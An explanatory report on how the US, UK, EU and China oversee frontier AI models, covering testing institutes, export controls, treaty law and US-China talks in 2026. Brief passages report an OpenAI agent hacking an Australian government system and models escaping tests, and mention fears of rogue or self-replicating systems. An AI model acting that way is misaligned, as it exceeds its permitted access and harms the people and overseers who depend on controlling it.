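# How governments coordinate oversight of frontier AI without a treaty

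## Frontier models and the governments that oversee them

Governments work together to examine the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and to hold one back where they think it necessary. They have no treaty for this and rely on leaders' meetings, talks between officials, memoranda between national testing institutes and joint declarations, none of which is legally binding. Governments need one another because companies in two countries build nearly all of these models, but the models affect people everywhere.

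A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and work through a long task on a computer. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal American think tank, similarly defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model that was at the frontier two years ago may therefore be ordinary now.

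The think tank puts three American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, clearly in the lead. It also lists Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. A developer's home government is the government of the country where the developer is based, which in practice is nearly always the United States or China. A partner government cooperates with a home government on oversight but has no direct authority over the developer. Britain is the clearest example.

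American and Chinese companies also tend to release their models differently. According to *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* in Tech Policy Press, American firms keep even their older models closed, while Chinese firms release their best models with open weights. Users can reach a closed model only through the company's servers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and run the model themselves.

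Harm from frontier AI can cross borders. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science which Bengio (2026) chaired with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, sorts the risks into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society such as mass job losses. Misuse crosses borders as easily as any cyberattack. In August 2026 researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The same article reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai used its models to find more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, which runs on servers worldwide. Whoever finds such a flaw first can repair or break into machines in every country. Malfunctions can also cross borders. In 2026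 an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government system, one of the cases behind the remark about agents "hacking governments" in Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

### What oversight consists of

Oversight means that a government examines a model and its developer and has the power to act on what it finds. Oversight has five parts, and a government can be strong in one but powerless in another.

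Before a model is released, outsiders can run it only if the developer agrees or a law requires the developer to let them. Testers may get the interface that customers will later use, or a version without the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. Testers who see only refusals learn little about what a determined user could get by working around the safeguards. American developers frequently give government testers a version without them, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, the US standards agency.

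Pre-release testing checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the public can use it. Testers set tasks and record how far the model gets. For instance, they might ask it to find an unknown flaw in a piece of software and then write code that exploits it. Some of this testing must be done in secret. Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment to judge whether the models could aid the spread of nuclear and radiological weapons, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

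A government that tests a model only before release will miss risks that arise later, because the model keeps changing. Hogue-Spears points out in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* that retraining a model or connecting it to a new tool can push it past a danger threshold that the first review did not cover. Monitoring after release therefore requires testing the model again and continuing to question the developer.

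Incident reports are the fourth part. The developer is often the first to know that a model has helped in an attack or escaped from a test, and without a duty to report, officials may hear of it late. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. China has had a national reporting regime since 1 November 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*, but it covers cybersecurity incidents in general. The American executive order of June 2026 contains no reporting duty.

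Finally, a government may use its power to restrict or stop a model by asking for a delay, limiting who can use the model, or ordering it off the market. Any of these can work on a closed model because the company controls the servers. Nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them, so oversight of those models depends almost entirely on what happens before release.

Four authorities matter most for the rest of the subject, and their powers differ a good deal.

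| | Who examines models | Power to compel access | Power to restrict a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI; the National Security Agency for cyber abilities | None; developers volunteer | Commerce Department, through export controls |
| United Kingdom | AISI | None | AISI has none |
| European Union | AI Office of the European Commission | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU |
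| China | No dedicated frontier-risk evaluator; the internet regulator reviews public services | Through the filing process, for services open to the Chinese public | The regulator can take down services that have not filed |

### The United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. It succeeded the US AI Safety Institute and is the AI industry's main government contact for testing. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test models before release and assess them further afterwards. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue in revised form, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By the May announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

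CAISI can make recommendations but cannot give orders. It does not issue licences or control the release of models, and the Asia Society's analysts stress that all its arrangements with the leading companies are voluntary. They call the general problem an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who know how to test a frontier model have little power and the agencies with power know less about testing. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluation reports.

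On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at cyber operations, and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The NSA's director uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", so the category depends only on cyber ability and leaves out, for example, skill in biology. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model falls into the category, give the government access to the model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

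The access lasts up to 30 days, counted back from the day the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. That day may come well before public release, though some news accounts, including PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order sets no minimum. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Under a closing clause, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

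Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a stronger tool, its export-control powers. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had launched on 9 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days, according to Hogue-Spears. Mythos returned first, for approved American organisations, and Fable returned globally on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June and said openly that the government had asked it to. It released the model broadly on 9 July.

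The Center for American Progress concludes that the United States now has a de facto licensing system, but a White House official has said that "no such permission is required or granted". Legally, the official has a point, since the order creates no duty to wait for approval. In practice, the think tank's description is more accurate. A company that turns down a government request now knows that the Commerce Department can take its product away within days of launch, and OpenAI's conduct two weeks after the Anthropic order fits that reading. In July, CNBC's sources said that the administration was also deciding which organisations got early access to new models from both companies, a choice the companies used to make themselves (Constantin 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

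Outsiders cannot check much of this against the framework itself, which was still secret in mid-October. The framework met its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Britain set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Few public bodies have as much experience of testing frontier models. AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release testing, and institutes in other countries, including the United States, use its open-source testing software, Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire the institute, point out that it cannot make a company share a model and that only new legislation could give it that power. It relies on developers'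 voluntary cooperation, which the White House interrupted for 17 days in September 2026 by asking American companies to hold new models back from British testers.

The European Union, by contrast, has written its powers into law. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the serious risks it poses. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how its powers escalate. Under Article 91, the office can demand documents. If these are not enough, or if a panel of independent scientists raises an alert, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model through a technical interface or the source code. Article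 93 lets it require changes and, in the extreme case, make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, as The Next Web explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. On paper they go far beyond Britain's, but none of the three articles requires a developer to wait for the AI Office's approval before release, so the EU has no equivalent of a fixed testing window. The office is also short of staff. Christoph calls the unit that oversees the riskiest models small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU expand its supervisory staff for general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030.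 In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first choice and the formal powers as a fallback. It had already had some success with persuasion by 1 June 2026, two months before the powers began, when it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos.

### China

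China controls AI mainly when a service is offered to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to people in China, but not to research or internal tools. Under Article 17, providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launch. By 28 February 2026, 796 services had completed this process, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. The CAC can take down services that have not filed, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

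China therefore already requires models to pass an assessment, which the United States officially does not, but that assessment looks mainly at content. Hogue-Spears argues that China could extend it to dangerous capabilities with new standards and no new legal theory. This is plausible, but it leaves open who would do the testing. The Asia Society finds no Chinese body with a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risks. The closest equivalent to AISI or CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 and which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's "self-described counterpart" to the foreign institutes. It is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that tests no models itself, although several of its members do.

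In the summer of 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. By October, China had introduced new export controls on AI, but *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's newsletter on Chinese policy, concluded that they would not end open-weight releases.

### Who bears the risk and who has authority

Only the United States and China can act directly on most frontier developers, and neither has a complete system for doing so. The EU has the next most power, but only over its own market. The European Commission can force an American model off sale in Europe and fine its developer, but it cannot stop the developer from training a successor, running it internally or selling it elsewhere. It has even less power over a Chinese laboratory that posts its model weights online and has little revenue in Europe to fine.

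Most countries have less leverage over frontier developers. Chile and Nigeria both nominated advisers to the International AI Safety Report, but neither hosts a frontier developer, and a company would lose little by leaving either market. Their hospitals and ministries use the same software as those elsewhere, so they are exposed both to the models and to decisions by the developer's home government. In June 2026, an American order aimed at foreigners cut off access to Fable 5 for everyone.

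A government in this position can ask the developer for access, or ask the home government for information, a share in the testing, or a warning when something goes wrong. Britain has done better at this than any other government, but even its access depends on American consent. In October 2026, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unanswered whether the US framework now in force allows developers to show their models to foreign governments at all.

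## What makes an agreement between governments non-binding

Britain's access to American models depends on promises that Britain cannot enforce in court, and nearly every arrangement between governments on frontier AI has the same weakness. These governments have chosen non-binding agreements over treaties. The two can be worded almost identically, and states have gone to court over which one they had signed.

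### The legal test

Most of the rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States signed it but never ratified it, although American officials accept much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states that is "governed by international law", "whatever its particular designation". A treaty can therefore be called a convention, protocol, exchange of letters or memorandum. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith, a rule lawyers call *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). Under Article 27, a government cannot use its domestic law to justify a failure to perform.

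Courts treat intention as essential to a treaty, although the definition does not mention it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, held in 2025 that the "intention of the parties to be legally bound is necessary" for a treaty. The law firm Fietta quotes this passage in its note on the case, *The ICJ rules on land and maritime dispute*. A written agreement that governments make without that intention is non-binding. A government that breaks one does not breach international law, so the other side has no legal claim to compensation.

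The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is drafting conclusions to help officials tell binding agreements from non-binding ones. Under the definition it provisionally adopted in 2026, a non-binding agreement is a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such" creates no rights or obligations, and has no other binding effects, under international law (Santalova, 2026, *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*). The draft conclusions also cover agreements made by ministries and agencies, so they would include a memorandum between two AI testing institutes.

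A non-binding agreement can still have indirect legal effects. In *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, Fife (2026) explains on behalf of the drafting committee that a non-binding text may help to interpret a treaty, and may be binding in the domestic law of one of its participants. In 1992, an arbitration tribunal hearing a dispute between the United States and Britain over charges at Heathrow airport found that a memorandum created no legal duties of its own, but used it to interpret the two countries' air services treaty.

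### Reading a text for intention

Governments usually signal by their choice of words whether they intend an agreement to be binding. The British Foreign Office gives its drafters one set of words for treaties and another for memoranda of understanding, and many other governments do something similar.

| Typical of a treaty | Typical of a non-binding text |
|---|---|
| shall | will, intend to |
| agree, undertake | decide, accept |
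| Parties | Participants |
| Article | Paragraph |
| enter into force | come into operation |

"Shall" expresses a duty, while "will" and "intend" express a plan. But not all governments read these words the same way, which Fife mentions as one of the practical difficulties in finding a common intention. For years American defence officials regarded many of their memoranda with Britain as binding, while British officials thought that writing "will" had made them non-binding.

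An agreement's final clauses are often good evidence of whether it is binding. A treaty typically ends with provisions on ratification, entry into force, withdrawal and disputes, which a statement of intent doesn't need. Who signs also matters. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can conclude a treaty without further proof of authority. Anyone else, such as the director of an AI institute, normally needs a document known as "full powers".

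Registration is another clue to whether a text is binding. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, so a government that registers a text presumably considers it a treaty. The lack of registration is only weak evidence that a text is non-binding, because an unregistered treaty still binds its parties, although they cannot rely on it before UN bodies, including the International Court of Justice.

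The simplest way to make an agreement non-binding is to say so in the text. The Commission's special rapporteur, who prepares its drafts, first proposed that such a statement should be "sufficient" to identify the participants' intention. Members changed this to "normally sufficient" because the rest of the text may contradict the statement. For example, a document might disclaim legal force but also provide for the settlement of legal disputes. Some members wanted a presumption that a text with a disclaimer is non-binding, but others objected that governments could then disclaim legal force regardless of what else they had written.

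A few texts deliberately combine binding and non-binding terms. Santalova cites the Yaoundé Code of Conduct and the Jeddah Amendment to the Djibouti Code of Conduct, two agreements against piracy and other crime at sea. By their own terms, both are non-binding except for a single provision, on mutual assistance in one and on consultations in the other. The special rapporteur had argued that one binding provision makes the whole text a treaty, but has since promised to address these exceptions in the commentary. If governments included a binding duty to warn each other of AI incidents in an otherwise non-binding agreement, they would face the same question of whether that duty makes the whole agreement a treaty.

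### Cases near the line

The best-known warning to careless drafters is the ICJ's 1994 judgment in *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain*. Saudi Arabia had been mediating a long dispute between the two Gulf states over islands, shoals and their maritime boundary. In December 1990, the foreign ministers of all three states signed minutes of their consultations in Doha. The minutes reaffirmed what the parties had agreed before and gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to find a solution, after which the parties could submit the matter to the ICJ. Qatar did so in July 1991, and Bahrain objected that the minutes were only a record of negotiations.

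The Court disagreed by 15 votes to 1. It looked at the terms of the minutes and the circumstances in which the ministers had drawn them up, and found that the minutes did more than summarise a discussion. They "enumerate the commitments to which the Parties have consented", and so created rights and obligations. Bahrain's foreign minister stated that he had never thought he was signing a binding agreement and that Bahrain's constitution would not have allowed him to. The Court did not think it necessary to consider either minister's intentions, because the minister had signed a text recording his government's commitments and could not later say that he had meant only a political understanding. The Court was also unpersuaded by Bahrain's point that Qatar had waited six months to register the minutes.

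Whether an agreement is binding depends on the intention expressed in its text, not on what a signatory privately believed. If officials at talks on AI sign minutes that list specific commitments and dates, they may therefore make a treaty by accident. A sentence stating that the minutes have no legal force would remove most of that risk.

A document's title does not guarantee that it is non-binding, as the Commission's drafters note, citing another ICJ case, *Somalia v. Kenya*. In 2017 the Court held that a memorandum of understanding between those countries was a treaty, partly because it contained a clause on entry into force. Conversely, the ICJ (2025) found by 14 votes to 1 that a document titled "Convention", which Gabon relied on to settle its boundaries with Equatorial Guinea, was not a treaty. According to the judgment, the terms gave some indication of an intention to be bound,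 but the parties had never put the document into effect and had kept negotiating for decades as though it did not bind them.

This seems hard to reconcile with the 1994 case, in which the Court gave later conduct little weight. The most likely explanation is that the Doha minutes contained clear commitments, whereas the judges in the newer case doubted that the "Convention" was meant to settle the boundary permanently. Several members of the Commission warned against drawing broad conclusions from the newer judgment, because the real question there was whether the document was a treaty or only a draft of one.

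The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is a much clearer example of a non-binding agreement. Leaders of 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed it to set out commitments on borders, human rights and military confidence-building. Some of these were as precise as a treaty's, such as giving at least 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Despite the formal signing and precise terms, the act was not a treaty. Its closing provisions describe it as not eligible for registration under Article 102 of the UN Charter, and President Ford said before signing that it was neither a treaty nor legally binding.

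In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted international inspections and limits on its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The document ran to more than 150 pages with its annexes, but it describes the measures as "voluntary", and nobody signed it. The US State Department told Congress that the deal was a set of political commitments, not a treaty or an executive agreement. Some related duties did bind states, but their legal force came from a UN Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal.

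President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. When Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice that July, it relied on a 1955 friendship treaty because the nuclear deal gave it no legal basis to sue.

### What the choice changes at home

The form of an agreement also determines how much say a legislature has. Under the US Constitution, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to make a treaty. Presidents conclude most of the country's binding international agreements as executive agreements, which are treaties under the Vienna Convention but not in the constitutional sense, so they do not go to the Senate for that vote. A non-binding agreement normally needs no vote in either chamber.

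The US Congress receives the texts of some non-binding agreements. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the executive to send Congress the texts of binding agreements other than treaties. Since September 2023, an amended version has also covered "qualifying non-binding instruments", which the State Department must report every month along with binding agreements. A text qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the leading member of either party on one of the relevant committees requests it in writing. This reporting requirement does not give Congress the power to veto the text.

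The act excludes non-binding arrangements made under the authority of the Defense Department or an intelligence agency. It could cover a memorandum between CAISI, which belongs to the Commerce Department, and a foreign institute, but probably not a similar arrangement made by the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department.

In Britain, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 generally requires the government to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The House of Commons can block ratification by voting against it, repeatedly if necessary. The House of Lords can object but cannot block it. These rules do not apply to a memorandum of understanding, because the act covers only agreements that are binding under international law.

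Britain and Rwanda first set out their asylum deal in a non-binding memorandum in April 2022. A Lords committee complained that this had let ministers avoid parliamentary scrutiny of an important policy. After the UK Supreme Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2023, the two governments replaced the memorandum with a binding treaty, which went before Parliament. The Lords voted to delay ratification, but the UK government ratified the treaty a few months later.

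The treaty also gave Rwanda access to a tribunal, where it sought at least £60 million after Britain cancelled the scheme. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Rwanda v UK Award* (2026) dealt with a brief exchange of diplomatic notes between the two governments in November 2024. According to Arab News' *Britain will not have to pay Rwanda millions over asylum deal*, a majority of the tribunal found that Rwanda had agreed in those notes to forgo the payments, so it lost its claim under the treaty.

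### Where agreements on AI fall

A memorandum between AI institutes is normally non-binding. It sets out how two bodies plan to share methods or test models together, and the officials who sign it rarely have authority to bind the state. The title alone doesn't settle its legal status, so a lawyer would still check the text for signs that it is binding, such as the word "shall", an entry-into-force clause or a procedure for legal disputes.

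Joint declarations are usually easier to classify. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union "resolve" to work together on AI risks, and the text has no ratification or entry-into-force clause. But a joint declaration can still be a treaty. In 1978 the ICJ said it knew of no rule preventing a joint communiqué from being a binding agreement to submit a dispute to a court.

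A fact sheet that one government publishes after a summit is further from a treaty than either of these. The White House issued one in September 2026, the month the United States and China announced the Super Intelligence Dialogue, their talks on advanced AI. Such a document is one side's account of what the leaders agreed, and the other side has not signed it or accepted its wording. It might be evidence of a spoken agreement, since Article 3 of the Vienna Convention preserves whatever legal force unwritten agreements have, but a court would need proof that both governments meant to be bound.

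A government can occasionally bind itself by a public statement alone. In 1974 the ICJ held that France had done so when its president and ministers announced an end to atmospheric nuclear tests. On that reasoning, an American fact sheet could bind only the United States, not China, and only if its wording showed a clear intention to be bound.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is clearly a treaty. It has the full set of final clauses, and states consent to it by ratifying it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind.

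The convention covers the whole life cycle of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its main obligations apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party must address the risks but can choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's obligations to these companies, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on its AI Act.

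The convention's exemptions exclude much of what frontier AI oversight covers. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would therefore often not apply to an unreleased model in a laboratory, and it might not apply to a classified evaluation of a model's skill at cyberattacks. The convention contains no procedure for one government to examine a model developed in another country.

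The convention has not yet entered into force either. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026: the EU and 20 countries, including Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and takes effect no sooner than three months after that. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. Even if four more ratifications had followed at once, the convention could not have taken effect before February 2027. Until it does, a signatory's only duty under the general law of treaties is not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose (Article 18 of the Vienna Convention), and a government can end that duty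 by making clear that it does not intend to join.

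## What talks between leaders and officials can settle

The United States and China have no treaty on frontier AI, so they deal with the subject through talks. They agreed to hold talks under President Biden in November 2023, let them lapse after one round, and agreed to talk again under President Trump in May 2026. They are not known to have signed any bilateral text on AI. The record consists mostly of readouts, the summaries each government publishes after a meeting, along with a White House fact sheet and officials' remarks to journalists.

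### Leaders, officials and outside experts

Leaders have too little time together to settle details. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes an hour-long meeting at which Trump also raised farm exports, Iran and oil shipments. But leaders can put a new subject on the agenda and give officials a mandate to work on it. When American and Chinese officials discussed trade and AI in New York in September 2026, the Chinese account in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) described them as "guided by the important consensus reached by the heads of state".

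Leaders can also trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another. A president can put soybean purchases and chip controls into one deal, while farm and AI officials can each offer only what falls within their own field. A contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum at Stanford University, describes such concessions around the May 2026 summit. The United States eased some export controls on AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, while China suspended its controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November.

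A limit carries more weight when a leader states it publicly than when an official does. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration did not require either side to remove any missiles, but diplomats quoted it for decades, and the five main nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022.

In a standing official dialogue, by contrast, mostly the same people meet repeatedly. They can define terms, compare procedures and agree who should call whom. They cannot go beyond their instructions, and their governments can stop the meetings to show displeasure. China did this in August 2022, when it cancelled several military dialogues and suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

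Academics, retired officials and company scientists also hold unofficial talks, which diplomats call Track 2. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a series on AI and national security since 2019, four years before the two governments agreed to talk. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and signed a statement on "red lines" for AI. They agreed that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

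People in Track 2 talks can try out an idea that a diplomat would need permission to raise. If the other side dislikes it, no government has made a concession. But the participants can't make commitments for their governments, and their ideas have no effect unless someone in government listens. Many of the Chinese participants work at institutions close to the state, so an American may not know whether a remark is a personal view or a message from Beijing.

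It is hard to tell how much these talks have influenced official ones. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested the governments discuss uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. The scientists in Beijing had raised similar dangers two years earlier, but so had the AI companies. Outside experts have continued to offer advice. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers a discussion at Brookings two weeks after the Washington summit, although this was a public panel, not a Track 2 meeting.

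### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Seven meetings make up the main official record.

| Meeting | Who met | Outcome on AI | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi | The governments would hold talks on AI | Separate readouts |
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Officials | An exchange of views | Separate statements |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Separate readouts with matching language |
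| Beijing, 14–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi | The governments would hold a dialogue on AI | Bessent, then China's foreign ministry |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng | Preparatory talks on an incident channel | Chinese state media and American press reports |
| Washington, 24 September 2026 | Trump and Xi | The Super Intelligence Dialogue and an incident channel | A Chinese readout, then a White House fact sheet |
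| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent | American television interviews |

Biden and Xi agreed in Woodside, California, that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. This gave officials a mandate for talks, which led to a meeting in Geneva six months later. The presidents announced no pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons, although some newspapers had predicted one.

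The American delegation in Geneva came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side. American officials said beforehand that they were not seeking a specific agreement and would not negotiate over export controls. Afterwards, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

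In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to match it. China therefore changed its public position by agreeing. The governments published no joint document, but both included the commitment in their readouts, so neither can easily claim that the other invented it.

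The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not stop either country from using AI to detect an incoming attack or recommend a response, and a president with a few minutes to judge an AI system's warning would still formally be in control. Neither government said how the other could check its compliance. Biden had only two months left in office, and the two governments held no dialogue afterward on carrying out the commitment.

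### Beijing, May 2026

Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) reports that AI had become a major part of the agenda by the time Trump visited Beijing. One reason was that new models were good at finding security flaws. The Carnegie Endowment noted that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had uncovered vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades, and expected Chinese models to catch up soon. It supported putting AI on the agenda but considered scepticism about official talks appropriate. In *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), Axios likewise saw a shared interest in keeping rogue systems from escaping, but doubted that either country could trust the other to follow security norms.

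According to The Wire China, American media reported three planned topics, which neither government confirmed: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Trump told reporters after the summit that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed ‘Standard’ AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* pointed out that no standard guardrails exist.

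The U.S. and Chinese presidents agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Bessent announced this first, and Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed it on 19 May, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The statement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) contains no date, agenda or list of participants for the dialogue.

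The Next Web called Trump's remarks more of a "procedural signal" than a substantive announcement on AI policy. The DigiChina contributor was more positive, counting the start of institution-building among the summit's less noticed achievements. These judgments are compatible because the governments had restarted official talks after a two-year gap but had not yet decided anything about AI itself.

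### New York and Washington, September 2026

Four months later, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met He Lifeng in New York. China's published account is mostly about trade, and its only sentence on AI states that the teams "held dialogues on AI-related issues". The American press gave more detail. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent had concentrated on creating a channel for AI incidents.

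Xi then met Trump at the White House on 24 September. China published its readout first. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes Xi as saying in the readout that the two countries could continue their dialogue, "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and keep the technology under human control. According to the same readout, Trump supports dialogue and closer cooperation because AI "concerns the future of humanity".

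Trump had sounded different that morning, when he wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. He added that the guardrail was the US Department of Justice. China's readout does not support his claim that China agreed, since preventing misuse together would require the two governments to do something new.

The White House released its fact sheet late on 25 September. According to the passages quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established the Super Intelligence Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", would hold the next exchange by November 2026, and had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel.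 This makes it the best-supported AI result of the summit.

The two accounts of the Dialogue differ slightly. The White House presented it as new, while Xi spoke of continuing a dialogue. But the American reference to a "next" exchange suggests that Washington also counted an earlier conversation, perhaps the one in New York. The summit named talks that officials had already begun and set a deadline for them.

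The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry responded that it respected Trump's choice and attached importance to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Two days later, Guo called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". The difference in wording does no practical harm, but it shows how one government's fact sheet can overstate what the other has accepted.

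### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the Dialogue (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. An exchange on testing would have brought the talks much closer to frontier AI oversight.

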